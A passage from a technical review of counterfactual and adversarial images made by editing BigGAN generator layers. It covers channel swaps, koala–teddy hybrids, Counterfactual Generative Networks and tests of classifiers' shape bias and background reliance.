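Two familiar methods are special cases of this formula. If only $p_0$ differs from zero, the edit is a move in the latent vector, like those in the searches of Zhao, Dua and Singh. If only $p_n$ differs from zero, the edit adds numbers directly to the finished image, which makes it an ordinary pixel perturbation. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, describe the same family using a single cut. They split the generator into an early part $D_1$ and a late part $D_2$, so that $D = D_2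 \circ D_1$, and search for the edit $p$ that solves

$$\min_p \; \text{distance}(x, x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x = D_2(D_1(z_0) + p) \;\text{ and }\; x \text{ fools the classifier}$$

Here $x_0 = D_2(D_1(z_0))$ is the unedited image. The edit applies to the latent vector if $D_1$ leaves its input unchanged, and to the pixels if $D_2$ leaves its input unchanged. Čermák and Adam preferred to split the generator somewhere in between. They argue that even a small edit near the latent vector can change what the whole picture shows, while an edit near the pixels has little meaning to a person.

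In BigGAN-deep, changing $z$ changes both the 4×4 grid and the gains and biases in the later blocks, whereas editing the grid directly leaves those gains and biases unchanged. In the original BigGAN, a researcher can keep them fixed by changing only the chunk $z_0$.

### Four kinds of edit

Replacing an activation $a$ with $b$ is the same as adding $b - a$ to it. The edits in this literature differ in which activations they change and how the researcher picks the new values.

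The most general kind of edit adds a learned array. An optimiser sets the array by following the gradient through the classifier and the generator, adjusting every channel at every position separately. The researcher doesn't choose what the edit changes in the image, and usually several things change at once. In one example from Dunn and colleagues, edits at all layers made a classifier label a volcano as a goldfish. The sky became darker, lava erupted, rocks appeared in the foreground, the slope became slightly flatter, and the texture of the trees and clouds changed. Comparing the two images doesn't show which of these changes were needed for the new label.

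An edit along a principal component doesn't involve a classifier at all. Principal component analysis takes a large set of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. Härkönen and colleagues applied it to the output of the first linear layer of the 512-pixel BigGAN-deep, using a million random latent vectors. They then converted each component back into a direction in $z$. If $x_j^k$ is the position of sample $j$ along component $k$, the matching latent direction $u_k$ is the one that minimises

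$$\sum_j \left\| u_k\, x_j^k - z_j \right\|^2$$

Because the layer is linear once the class is fixed, the directions $u_k$ are the ones in $z$ that its weights amplify most. A user edits a picture by adding a multiple of $u_k$ to $z$, which tends to produce a single broad change, such as zooming in or shifting the object sideways. The generator could have made the edited picture anyway, as long as every block receives the same new $z$.

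A researcher can also change one part of the picture by replacing a square region of the grid across all channels. In the 512-pixel model, one position in a 16×16 grid corresponds to 32×32 pixels in the finished image, so the choice of layer limits how precisely the region can be placed. Filters in later blocks combine activations from both sides of the region's border, so they can produce a transition where pasted pixels would leave a hard edge. This also spreads the change somewhat beyond the square. An edit made before the attention block can affect distant parts of the picture as well.

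A researcher can also replace some of a layer's channels across the whole image. If those channels represent trees, this can add or remove trees wherever they fit the scene, while the other channels keep the rest of the scene in place. The new values can be zeros or other constants, or they can be activations from another image, which produces a hybrid of the two images.

### Channels that draw objects

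In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made the most careful measurements of what individual channels do. They studied Progressive GAN, an earlier generator that takes no class input, in versions trained on scenes such as kitchens, churches or living rooms. They first looked for channels that were active where a particular kind of object appeared. For each channel, they enlarged its grid to the size of the image and marked the positions with high activations. They then used a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, to find the area a given object covered. Their score was the overlap between the two areas divided by the total area that either covered.

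One channel in the dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter. Because the threshold for counting a match was only 0.05, Bau and his co-authors also asked online workers to describe what 512 channels of one living-room layer responded to. The workers agreed on a word for 201 of them. The automatic method had a confident label for 154 of these, and most raters in another group judged the label accurate in 149 cases.

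In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, the first layer had almost no channels that matched an object, only two that tended to respond to the ceiling. Many channels in layers 4 to 7 matched objects such as sofas, or parts of objects. From layer 10 onward, channels mostly matched materials, edges and colours. These counts are good evidence that late layers deal with fine detail. They are weaker evidence about what the generator's early layers do, because the segmentation network has labels for objects, parts and materials but none for pose or camera angle, so a first-layer channel that set the camera angle would not have matched any label.

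A channel can be active wherever there are trees without causing the trees. To test for causes, Bau and colleagues forced sets of channels off by setting them to zero, or on by setting them to a constant $k$, the average activation where the object is present. If $f$ is the rest of the generator and $r$ stands for the activations left alone, the two images are

$$x_{\text{off}} = f(0, r), \qquad x_{\text{on}} = f(k, r)$$

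The causal effect of the channels on an object is how much more of the object the segmentation network detects in $x_{\text{on}}$ than in $x_{\text{off}}$, averaged over many images and positions. Objects tend to depend on several channels, so the researchers used an optimiser to find the set of 20 channels with the largest joint effect.

Turning off 20 of the 512 channels in layer 4 removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, depending on which 20 were turned off. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and his co-authors suspect that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training photograph contains it, as with chairs in conference rooms.

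The researchers also turned on 20 door channels at a single position in pictures of churches. On a building, this often produced a door with a suitable size, orientation and material. In the sky or on a tree, it usually produced nothing visible. The change grew through the later layers until layer 12, and it had much more effect near buildings than near sky or trees. If a classifier's answer stays the same after such an edit, the edit may not have drawn a door, so the result doesn't show that the classifier ignores doors.

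Some channels mainly produce defects. Bau and his co-authors picked out 20 of these channels by eye in a layer of 512 and turned them off. This improved the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while turning off 20 random channels left it at 43.17. An optimiser that is free to change any activation can make such defects worse, and a classifier may then fail because the picture is malformed.

These interventions are strong evidence that channels in a middle layer cause objects to appear. But nearly all of them edited layer 4, so they don't show how the effects of editing early and late layers differ. The layer counts also may not apply well to BigGAN. Progressive GAN receives its latent vector only at the start, whereas BigGAN supplies class information to every block, which could leave less for the middle channels to represent.

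### Different latent vectors for different layers

The main test of the ordering in BigGAN comes from Härkönen and colleagues, who added layer-by-layer control by giving different blocks different latent vectors. In one demonstration, they substituted another picture's latent vector from layer 1, 4 or 8 onward. The substitution from layer 1 changed the entire image, while the one from layer 8 made subtler, more local changes. The late substitutions had similar effects on the colour and texture of a dog and a church.

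Applying principal components to a limited range of layers gave more specific edits. Some components changed the cloudiness, the time of day or how lush the foliage was. In all the generators examined, changes of viewpoint and large-scale shape came from roughly the first 20 components, and later ones did not change the layout. In BigGAN, the first component shifted the object and the seventh zoomed, for every class tested. The effect of later components could depend on the class, so the same move towards blue could suggest winter in one class and night in another.

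All these descriptions come from looking at selected examples, without using a network to measure shape or texture. The way BigGAN uses the latent vector $z$ also partly guarantees the result. In a late block, $z$ only sets gains and biases for whole channels, so changing it there can do little to move an object that earlier blocks have already placed.

An edit to the activations has no such restriction. A large enough edit after the last block could draw a new object, just as a large enough pixel perturbation could. The coarse-to-fine ordering therefore holds only for edits that are small or stay close to what the generator normally produces, so choosing a late layer doesn't by itself ensure that only texture will change.

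Even an edit that makes the intended change can change something else too. Härkönen and colleagues found that rotating a dog often opened its mouth, perhaps because the two often occur together in photographs of dogs. If a classifier's answer changes after such an edit, the cause may be the open mouth rather than the rotation.

### Edits at three layers and scrambled blocks

Čermák and Adam edited activations at different depths. They used BigBiGAN, a relative of BigGAN that has no class input but includes an encoder, a network that estimates the latent vector of a photograph. They encoded hand-picked photographs of animals and looked for edits that made the classifier EfficientNet-B0 output "broccoli". They started from a picture of broccoli that the classifier labelled correctly and moved step by step towards the animal, stepping back whenever the label changed. After 1,000 steps, the image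 looked like the animal but was still labelled "broccoli".

They ran the search at three layers. Editing at the first layer turned a bird completely black and made the background uniform. Edits at the second layer, which they used for their main results, included a longer beak, different fur and lighter grass. At the third layer, the difference between the edited and original images no longer showed the bird's outline, and the edit looked almost like a pixel perturbation. This matches the expected ordering. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the search minimised the distance between finished images at every layer.

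The evidence is thin, consisting of a few pictures that Čermák and Adam judged by eye. The choice of starting broccoli picture also affected the results. One picture biased them toward white, and this bias remained visible after edits at the first layer but made almost no difference at the third. Some of the coarse changes at the first layer may therefore come from the particular broccoli picture used.

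In *Aesthetics and neural network image representations*, Janik (2021) replaced all the weights in one block of the 256-pixel BigGAN-deep with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained ones. This gives an idea of what each block contributes, though it isn't a layer edit, because it damages the block for every picture.

Scrambling the first block removed any resemblance to the original object. Scrambling the second gave odd but sharp pictures in which the main shape often survived in unrelated materials, such as a round espresso or a triangular volcano. Scrambling a slightly later block made the pictures lose their sharpness and realistic detail, and scrambling still later blocks left the object increasingly recognisable. Janik judged the images by eye, but also published results from 24 consecutive random seeds for two of the classes, so the effect is less likely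 to come from selecting favourable images.

The pictures from later blocks fit the coarse-to-fine ordering well. The second block fits less well, because scrambling it changed the materials but left the broad shape in place, though for strawberries the red texture survived. The shape may survive because the block's shortcut path carries the coarse layout past the damaged weights, but the first block has a shortcut too, and scrambling that block destroyed everything. Material and shape both seem to depend on the early blocks, which is plausible if those blocks have to determine whether the image shows a cup or a mountain. An edit to an early layer may therefore change texture along with shape.

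### Why edit sizes can't be compared across layers

An edit of a given size has a different meaning in each layer, so edit sizes can't be compared across layers. If a small edit to one layer fools a classifier and only a large edit to another layer does, this doesn't show that the classifier depends more on the first layer's features.

Some activations normally range from −1 to 1 and others from −0.1 to 0.1, so adding 0.5 disturbs the second group much more. Dunn and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of every activation over many images and adding $p_i \odot \sigma_i$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Each number in $p_i$ is therefore in units of standard deviations. They measured the size of an edit by its $\ell_2$ norm.

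This correction doesn't account for the number of activations, which grows enormously through the network. In the 512-pixel BigGAN-deep, the architecture published by Brock and colleagues gives 4 × 4 × 2,048 = 32,768 activations in the first grid and 512 × 512 × 128 = 33,554,432 after the last block. Suppose an edit has length 36, roughly the average that Dunn and his co-authors needed to fool EfficientNet-B4 when they could edit every layer. If the edit falls on a single grid with $N$ activations and moves all of them equally, each moves by

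$$\frac{36}{\sqrt{N}} \text{ standard deviations}$$

| Grid | Channels | Activations | Change in each, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 0.199 |
| 8×8 | 2,048 | 131,072 | 0.099 |
| 16×16 | 1,024 | 262,144 | 0.070 |
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 0.035 |
| 64×64 | 512 | 2,097,152 | 0.025 |
| 128×128 | 256 | 4,194,304 | 0.018 |
| 256×256 | 128 | 8,388,608 | 0.012 |
| 512×512 | 128 | 33,554,432 | 0.006 |

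The last block has 1,024 times as many activations as the first grid, so an edit of the same length moves each activation only one thirty-second as far. Moving every activation in the last block by 0.2 standard deviations would require an edit of length about 1,150.

An optimiser won't spread the change evenly, though. Suppose it concentrates the edit on as few activations as possible, moving each by one standard deviation. An edit of length 36 can then change 36² = 1,296 activations. In the first grid, that is less than two thirds of the channels at one of the 16 positions, each of which corresponds to a 128×128 square of the finished image. In the last block, it is all the channels at about ten pixels. An edit of the same length could therefore reshape a dog's head in the first grid but alter only a speck in the last block.

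A smaller change per activation can still have just as large an effect. The output layer adds up many activations to produce each pixel, so thousands of tiny changes in the right directions can accumulate. Classifiers add up many small pixel changes in the same way, which is why pixel perturbations can cause misclassifications.

Comparing two classifiers is safer, as long as the edits are made to the same layers, and Dunn and his co-authors recommend using their results this way. To compare layers, a researcher can measure how much each edit changes the finished image, as Čermák and Adam did. This puts all the edits on one scale, but pixel distance is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed.

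### Unequal directions in the latent vector

Distances in the latent vector have a similar problem, even though BigGAN draws all its numbers from the same distribution. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how fast the picture changes along different directions in $z$. For a small step $\delta$, they approximate the squared distance between the two images as

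$$d^2(z, z + \delta) \approx \delta^{\top} H(z)\, \delta$$

where $H(z)$ is a matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the latent vector, and each eigenvalue gives the squared change in the image per unit step in that direction. If one eigenvalue is 10,000 times another, the same step changes the image about 100 times as much.

For $d$, they used LPIPS, which compares two images through the activations of a pretrained image network and approximates people's judgements of similarity. The result could have reflected that network's biases. But when they repeated the calculation for BigGAN with pixel differences, the entries of $H$ had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals.

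In the 256-pixel BigGAN-deep, 29 of the 128 latent directions account for 99 percent of the sum of the eigenvalues. For the class embedding, 8 of 128 directions account for the same share. Moving along the strongest latent directions changed which way an animal's head faced, its size or how close it seemed. Weaker directions changed the background and shading, and some made barely visible changes to pixels.

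Wang and Ponce also tested whether people could see these changes. They showed 185 online participants pictures from four generators, including BigGAN, before and after moves in various directions. For the ten strongest directions, 93.5 percent reported seeing a change, compared with 48.5 percent for the ten weakest, even though the steps along the strongest directions were 5 to 10 times shorter. But the strong directions weren't the only meaningful ones, since 89.8 percent of participants noticed changes along random directions outside the strongest 15 and found them about as easy to describe.

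The inequality is easy to miss partly because a random direction mixes all the eigenvectors. Its effect averages over strong and weak ones, so most random directions look about equally powerful. The strong directions are also similar throughout BigGAN's latent space. When Wang and Ponce applied the directions from one random point at another, the logarithms of their strengths had an average correlation of 0.93 with the eigenvalues there. Newer generators may be less regular. According to *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025), state-of-the-art models often change the picture abruptly during a gradual move between two latent vectors.

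In BigGAN-deep, the latent directions that most affect the first block are also ones that the later blocks amplify strongly. This alignment disappeared when Wang and Ponce shuffled the network's weights, so it is a product of training. Moving $z$ along one of these directions is therefore likely to change coarse and fine features together.

Splitting the latent vector into chunks may better separate the layers' effects. Like the original BigGAN, BigBiGAN sends six chunks of 20 numbers to different parts of the network. Its eigenvalues fall in steps, which Wang and Ponce attribute to the chunks. About 21 directions account for 99 percent of the eigenvalue total, 41 for 99.9 percent and 62 for 99.99 percent, close to the 20, 40 and 60 numbers in one, two and three chunks. A single chunk therefore seems to cause most of the change in the image, most likely the one that feeds the 4×4 grid.

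Wang and Ponce found that, in every generator they tested, moving in some directions in $z$ changes the image much more than moving the same distance in others. A short move in a strong direction can turn an animal's head, while a much longer move in a weak one may change nothing a person can see. This is a problem for any search that uses distance in $z$ to keep an edit small, and for Zhao, Dua and Singh's proposal to compare classifiers by such distances.

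## Counterfactual images made by swapping parts of the generator's state

A researcher who adds numbers to a generator's activations has to choose the size of the change, and a change of the same size has different effects in different layers. Copying activations from another picture avoids this choice. The generator computed the copied values while drawing that picture, so each one is within its normal range. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) develops a theory of such swaps and uses them to make BigGAN-deep draw mixtures of two classes, such as a koala and a teddy bear.

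### Faithful edits and modular groups

A counterfactual image is the picture the generator would have drawn if part of its internal state had been different. To make one, the researcher keeps the latent vector $z$ fixed, chooses a subset $E$ of the internal variables (usually some of the channels in one layer), assigns new values $h$ to them, and runs the rest of the generator as usual:

$$x_{\text{cf}} = g_{E \leftarrow h}(z)$$

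Dunn and colleagues add an array to a block's output, which gives that output new values, so their edited images are also counterfactual in this sense.

Besserve and his co-authors call an edit faithful if the unedited generator could have produced each resulting image from some latent vector. Setting one activation to a huge value usually fails this test, because it can saturate the later layers and leave artefacts. Putting a teddy bear in a tree may also fail, if BigGAN never produces that scene without the edit, so an unfaithful edit isn't always bad.

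A group of channels is modular if its possible states combine freely with the possible states of the other channels in the layer. Let $V$ be the set of states the whole layer can reach as $z$ varies, $V_E$ the states the group can reach, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ the states the other channels can reach. The group is modular when

$$V = V_E \times V_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose one group of channels sets the background (snow or sand) and the other channels set the animal (penguin or camel). If the generator only produces penguins on snow and camels on sand, the background group isn't modular. Swapping it can give the later layers a penguin on sand, a combination they never received in training, and the result is hard to predict. If the generator can produce all four combinations, the group is modular, even if two are rare. Every swap then gives the later layers a state that some latent vector could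 also produce, so the edit is faithful.

Modularity depends on which combinations are possible, not on how often they occur. Skin colour and hair colour are correlated in photographs of people, so an accurate generator must reproduce that correlation, but its channels for hair could still be modular.

A group is certain to be modular if it and the rest of the layer depend on separate parts of $z$. BigGAN-deep doesn't meet this condition, because every block receives all of $z$. Exact modularity is unlikely there. With the class fixed, a layer's states can vary along at most 128 dimensions, one for each number in $z$. If two groups each respond to all 128 numbers, combining their states freely would take 256 dimensions. In practice, groups can be only roughly modular, so researchers have to look at the swapped pictures to see how well the swaps work.

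### Counterfactual explanations

The word "counterfactual" has another meaning in research on explaining automated decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of a person who is refused a loan because of an income of £30,000. A counterfactual explanation describes how the facts would have had to differ for the bank to agree, and usually looks for the smallest such difference. For images, *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) defines it as a minimal but visible and meaningful change $\delta$ that moves the classifier's answer to another class $y'$:

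$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f(x + \delta) = y'$$

This definition includes the classifier, whereas a counterfactual image in Besserve and colleagues' sense involves only the generator. A swap may change the picture a great deal without changing the classifier's answer. This suits an experiment, in which the researcher chooses the change first and then observes the answer. Čermák and Adam's search for the smallest edit that fools a classifier is closer to a counterfactual explanation.

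*[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"* (Bagad, Hilders and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the second meaning with a classifier that separates black bears from polar bears. The change that makes the classifier answer "polar bear" might be white fur, or snow behind a bear that is still black. The snow case would show that the classifier relies on the background.

### How to make a hybrid

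Besserve and colleagues call their swapped pictures hybrids. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw two latent vectors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, independently at random and generate an image from each.
2. Choose a layer and a group $E$ of its channels.
3. Take the activations of $E$ from the second image and the activations of all the other channels in that layer from the first.
4. Combine them into one complete layer output and run the remaining layers.

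If $E$ sets the background, the hybrid should show the first image's object in front of the second image's background. If the two images belong to different classes, the class embedding in BigGAN's later blocks matches only one of them.

An influence map shows where in the picture a swap acts. It is the average absolute change in each pixel over many random pairs of latent vectors:

$$\text{IM}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\, z_2}\,\big|\, x_{\text{hybrid}}(z_1, z_2) - g(z_1) \,\big|$$

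The absolute value matters because a swap may brighten a pixel in one image and darken it in another, and these changes would otherwise cancel out.

A layer can have hundreds of channels, far too many for anyone to try every possible group. Besserve and his co-authors therefore compute an influence map for each channel separately and group the channels whose maps look alike. They smooth each map, set the quarter of the pixels with the largest values to 1, and set the rest to 0. Stacking the maps gives a matrix $S$ with a row for each channel and a column for each pixel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates it as

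$$S \approx WH$$

where no entry of $W$ or $H$ is negative. Each of the $K$ rows of $H$ is a template map, and $W$ records how much each template contributes to each channel's map. Every channel joins the group of its strongest template. The researcher chooses $K$.

This needs no segmentation network or labels, unlike the method of Bau and colleagues. However, an influence map only shows where a channel affects the image, not what it produces there. Channels for an animal's fur and channels for the shape of its head have similar maps, so they may end up in the same group. Averaging over images also works best when objects are always in the same place.

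Besserve and colleagues first tested the method on generators of cropped face photographs, where this is roughly true. In one generator, three groups corresponded to background, face and hair. When they repeated the grouping on overlapping subsets of the channels, the results agreed by more than 90 percent with three groups and considerably less with four. For a more advanced face generator, the hybrids' FID from real photographs was 2 to 16 percent higher than that of ordinary generated faces, so the swaps reduced image quality only slightly. Objects in ImageNet vary much more in position and size than cropped faces do.

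*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) sets out three checks on counterfactual images. Setting a property to the value it already has should leave the image unchanged, changing it and then changing it back should restore the original, and changing it should produce the intended new value. Swaps inside a generator pass the first two checks automatically, because the researcher can put back the exact stored activations. The third is harder because it requires judging whether the hybrid has the new background. The paper suggests that a program or a trained classifier could do this, but a classifier used as the judge may make the same mistakes as the classifier under test.

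### Hybrids of birds, koalas and teddy bears

Besserve and his co-authors used the published 256-pixel BigGAN-deep, which has twelve blocks, without retraining it. They sorted the channels into three groups and swapped channels at blocks 4 to 7. Swapping the channels of two successive layers in a block worked better than swapping those of a single layer.

With cocks and ostriches, swaps at block 7 could change the background while leaving the bird nearly the same. One swap at block 5 produced a bird whose shape was part cock and part ostrich. Koalas and teddy bears were a harder test because they are different kinds of object. One hybrid was a teddy bear in a tree. Another, which the researchers call a "teddy-koala", had a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour, on a plain indoor background with a wooden texture.

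They then gave the koala–teddy hybrids to four ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, Inception-v3, NASNet-large and Inception-ResNet-v2. For each block, they measured how often a classifier recognised each of the two original classes and kept the higher rate. This rate tended to be higher for later blocks. The rise is probably due more to the edits than to the classifiers, because swaps near the output changed the pixels very little and left the hybrid almost identical to an original.

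The classifiers differed most at blocks 5 and 6, where Inception-ResNet-v2 clearly had the highest recognition rate. This doesn't necessarily make it the least dependent on background, because either class counts as correct. A classifier that labelled every teddy bear in a tree "koala" because of the tree could also score well.

The researchers also published each classifier's answers for three randomly chosen hybrids:

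| Classifier | Hybrid 1 | Hybrid 2 | Hybrid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | koala | koala | koala |
| Inception-v3 | koala | koala | teddy |
| NASNet-large | koala | teddy | teddy |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | koala | teddy | koala |

They regard all three hybrids as roughly a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings, so they count "teddy" as the right answer and conclude that NASNet-large is the most robust to a change of context. Three images are far too few to rank four classifiers. Inception-ResNet-v2 gave the answer they count as wrong on two of the three, even though it had the highest recognition rate at the middle blocks.

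Besserve and colleagues also measured how undecided ResNet-50 was, using the entropy of its confidences in the ten classes that ranked highest across all the hybrids:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{10} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the confidence and high when the confidence is spread out. It was low for the koala–teddy hybrids made at block 4, in which the object's texture was well drawn, and the researchers concluded that texture matters to the classifier's decision. But the worst-drawn hybrids at block 6 had high entropy, so the differences may reflect overall image quality, of which texture is only one part.

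### The correct label of a "teddy-koala"

Most people would presumably call a teddy bear in a tree a teddy bear, so a classifier that outputs "koala" has made a mistake. But the teddy-koala takes its texture from one class and its colour from the other, so people might split between the two names, accept both or reject both. If they can't agree, the picture has no true label, so no answer counts as a mistake.

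Disagreement between classifiers can still be informative. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) deliberately created images on which two classifiers, $A$ and $B$, gave incompatible answers. They searched for images with a high value of

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a),\; 1 - p_A(b),\; p_B(b),\; 1 - p_B(a)\,\}$$

The score is high only if $A$ detects class $a$ and not $b$, while $B$ detects $b$ and not $a$. At least one of them must then be wrong, whatever the true label is, so the search needs no labels.

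This reasoning requires classifiers that judge each class separately, as theirs did. If one such classifier outputs "teddy and no koala" and another outputs "koala and no teddy", they contradict each other, and both are wrong if people see both animals or neither. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have to give a single answer, so one can answer "teddy" and another "koala" for an even mixture, and both answers may be defensible. Their disagreement shows that they respond differently to the same mixture of features, but not which one is wrong or which feature made the difference. To find the feature, a researcher would have to swap the groups one at a time.

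Golan and his co-authors used people's judgements to decide between classifiers. Thirty people looked at 820 images of digits, 720 of them controversial, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100 percent, so a person could report several digits or none. When both classifiers in a pair had learned only to assign labels, the images were often meaningless to people, which was evidence against both classifiers. The same kind of rating would show which koala–teddy hybrids have a clear label and which should be left out when counting mistakes.

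### Counterfactual Generative Networks

Sauer and Geiger (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Generative Networks* that swapping channels gives no direct control over an image's properties, since a researcher has to work with whatever groups the trained generator contains. Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020) followed up the work on hybrids with *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*. They found with toy examples that ordinary training can work against independence between a generator's parts, and suggested enforcing independence during training. Sauer and Geiger did this by using separate networks for shape, texture and background, each starting as a copy of the 256-pixel BigGAN-deep.

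The shape network produces a mask $m$, with values near 1 where the object is and near 0 elsewhere. It gets the mask by passing BigGAN's picture through U2-Net, a network that marks the most prominent object in an image. The texture network produces $f$, a picture filled with the object's surface. In training, it learns to imitate a 6×6 grid of small patches taken from where the mask is strongest. The background network produces $b$. Its training penalises anything that U2-Net marks as prominent, so the object gradually shrinks and disappears. A fixed formula then combines the three outputs:

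$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b$$

During training, all three networks receive the same class and random numbers, and their combined image has to resemble the one an unmodified BigGAN generates from those inputs. Afterwards, each network can receive a different class, which gives a billion combinations (1,000³). One published example has the shape of a cottontail rabbit, the texture of a cabbage and a valley as its background. The mask contains only the object's outline, and details inside it, such as an eye, come from the texture network, so "shape" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday language.

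Sauer and Geiger describe several failures. If the object is small, such as a bird high in the sky, its texture picture may be mostly sky. Traces of the old object, such as a dog's snout, can remain in the background, although the new object usually covers them. The pictures are also less realistic than BigGAN's own. Even when all three networks receive the same class, the Inception Score is 130.2, compared with 202.9 for unmodified BigGAN. The method also assumes that every image divides neatly into one object and a background.

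These counterfactual images were made mainly to train classifiers, so the results show how a classifier changes after training on them and are only indirect evidence about how an existing classifier decides. A ResNet-50 with three output layers, or heads, was trained on equal numbers of real and counterfactual images. On the counterfactual images, one head learned to predict the shape's class, another the texture's and the third the background's. The classifier averages the three heads' outputs to give its final answer.

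### Results on shape bias

Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised the usual test of shape bias in 2018. It has 1,280 images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, the shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

In Sauer and Geiger's comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4 percent. In their own classifier, the shape head had a shape bias of 54.8 percent, the texture head 16.7 percent and the background head 22.9 percent. This classifier's ImageNet accuracy was 74.0 percent, slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.1 percent. Training only on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings raised the shape bias to 81.4 percent but reduced accuracy to 60.2 percent.

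The counterfactual images clearly changed the heads' preferences in the intended directions. It is less clear whether the shape head became better at recognising shapes, because the score is a ratio. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. A higher score may therefore mean only that the classifier has become worse at recognising textures. Many of the test images are also hard to recognise. When convolutional classifiers could choose from all their labels, they named the shape's class in only 4 percent of cases on average and the texture's class in 21 percent.

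The test images have texture in the background as well as on the object, which gives texture an advantage over shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture consistently raised the shape bias across 86 networks, although the networks hadn't changed.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed the images to reduce fine texture, and 83 percent when they cut the images into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up small parts of objects, it kept only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. The researchers conclude that these classifiers rely mostly on local shape, such as the form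 of an ear. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because by their own measure the smoothing left about half of the texture in place. But if they are right, Counterfactual Generative Networks put some of the most important shape information in the texture network, since the mask contains only the outline.

### Results on background reliance

To measure how much a classifier depends on the background, Sauer and Geiger used a test from *Noise or Signal* (2020). The test places objects from nine broad ImageNet classes on backgrounds taken from other photographs, of the same class in one set of images and of a random class in the other. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the artefacts of pasting should largely cancel out. The five ImageNet classifiers in the original test had gaps of 6.0 to 13.6 percentage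 points.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and repainted photographs | 85.9% | 78.5% | 7.4 |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |
| ImageNet and counterfactual images | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |

Counterfactual images more than halved the gap, but accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, while accuracy on same-class backgrounds fell by 2.8. Most of the reduction therefore came from the classifier benefiting less from matching backgrounds, and only a small part from recognising more objects against unfamiliar backgrounds. Training directly on objects with random backgrounds almost eliminated the gap, but accuracy was much lower on both sets.

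Newer classifiers still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted real ImageNet objects onto 1,137 photographs from which they had removed the original object. They tested 35 models, including vision transformers and models trained on both images and text. Accuracy fell steadily as the backgrounds came from classes less similar to the object's, with a gap of about 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar. They measured similarity with the weights of trained classifiers, and the steady decline didn't appear when they used WordNet distances instead. On a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with signs of human activity, accuracy rose as the object became less typical of the scene.

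Two groups of students at the University of Amsterdam tried to repeat Sauer and Geiger's ImageNet results using a reduced dataset of about 35,000 training images. One group, Bagad and colleagues, found a similar pattern, with a shape bias of 49.1 percent for the shape head and 20.5 percent for the texture head, and a background gap of 4.9 points. They could recognise the intended shape, texture and background in the generated pictures, but called them "highly unrealistic". Their classifier also did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on three collections of unusual images. On sketches, for example, it scored 11.8 percent, compared with 24.1 percent for the ResNet-50. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.6 to 56.8 percent, so fine-tuning on so few images may have caused much of the drop in performance.

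Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, found no gain in shape bias, which was 47.0 percent for the shape head and 48.1 percent for their ordinary classifier. Their test accuracy fell from 73.1 to 11.4 percent. Bagad and colleagues had reached 56.2 percent with the same reduced dataset, so the drop probably came from a problem in training and is weak evidence against the method. Ankit and colleagues also looked for classes with poor counterfactual images, and found that for "cliff dwelling" and "American chameleon" texture and background were so mixed that some images contained no visible object.

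## Measuring a classifier's robustness to coarse and fine changes

With the koala and teddy bear hybrids, the researchers chose a change first and then looked at the classifier's answer. In 2020, Dunn and colleagues instead chose a wrong answer first and measured how large an edit was needed to produce it. They tested four ImageNet classifiers with edits at different depths in BigGAN-deep. Two of the classifiers had been trained to resist small pixel changes. These two were much harder to fool with fine edits than an ordinary classifier, but easier to fool with coarse ones.

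### The search for a small edit

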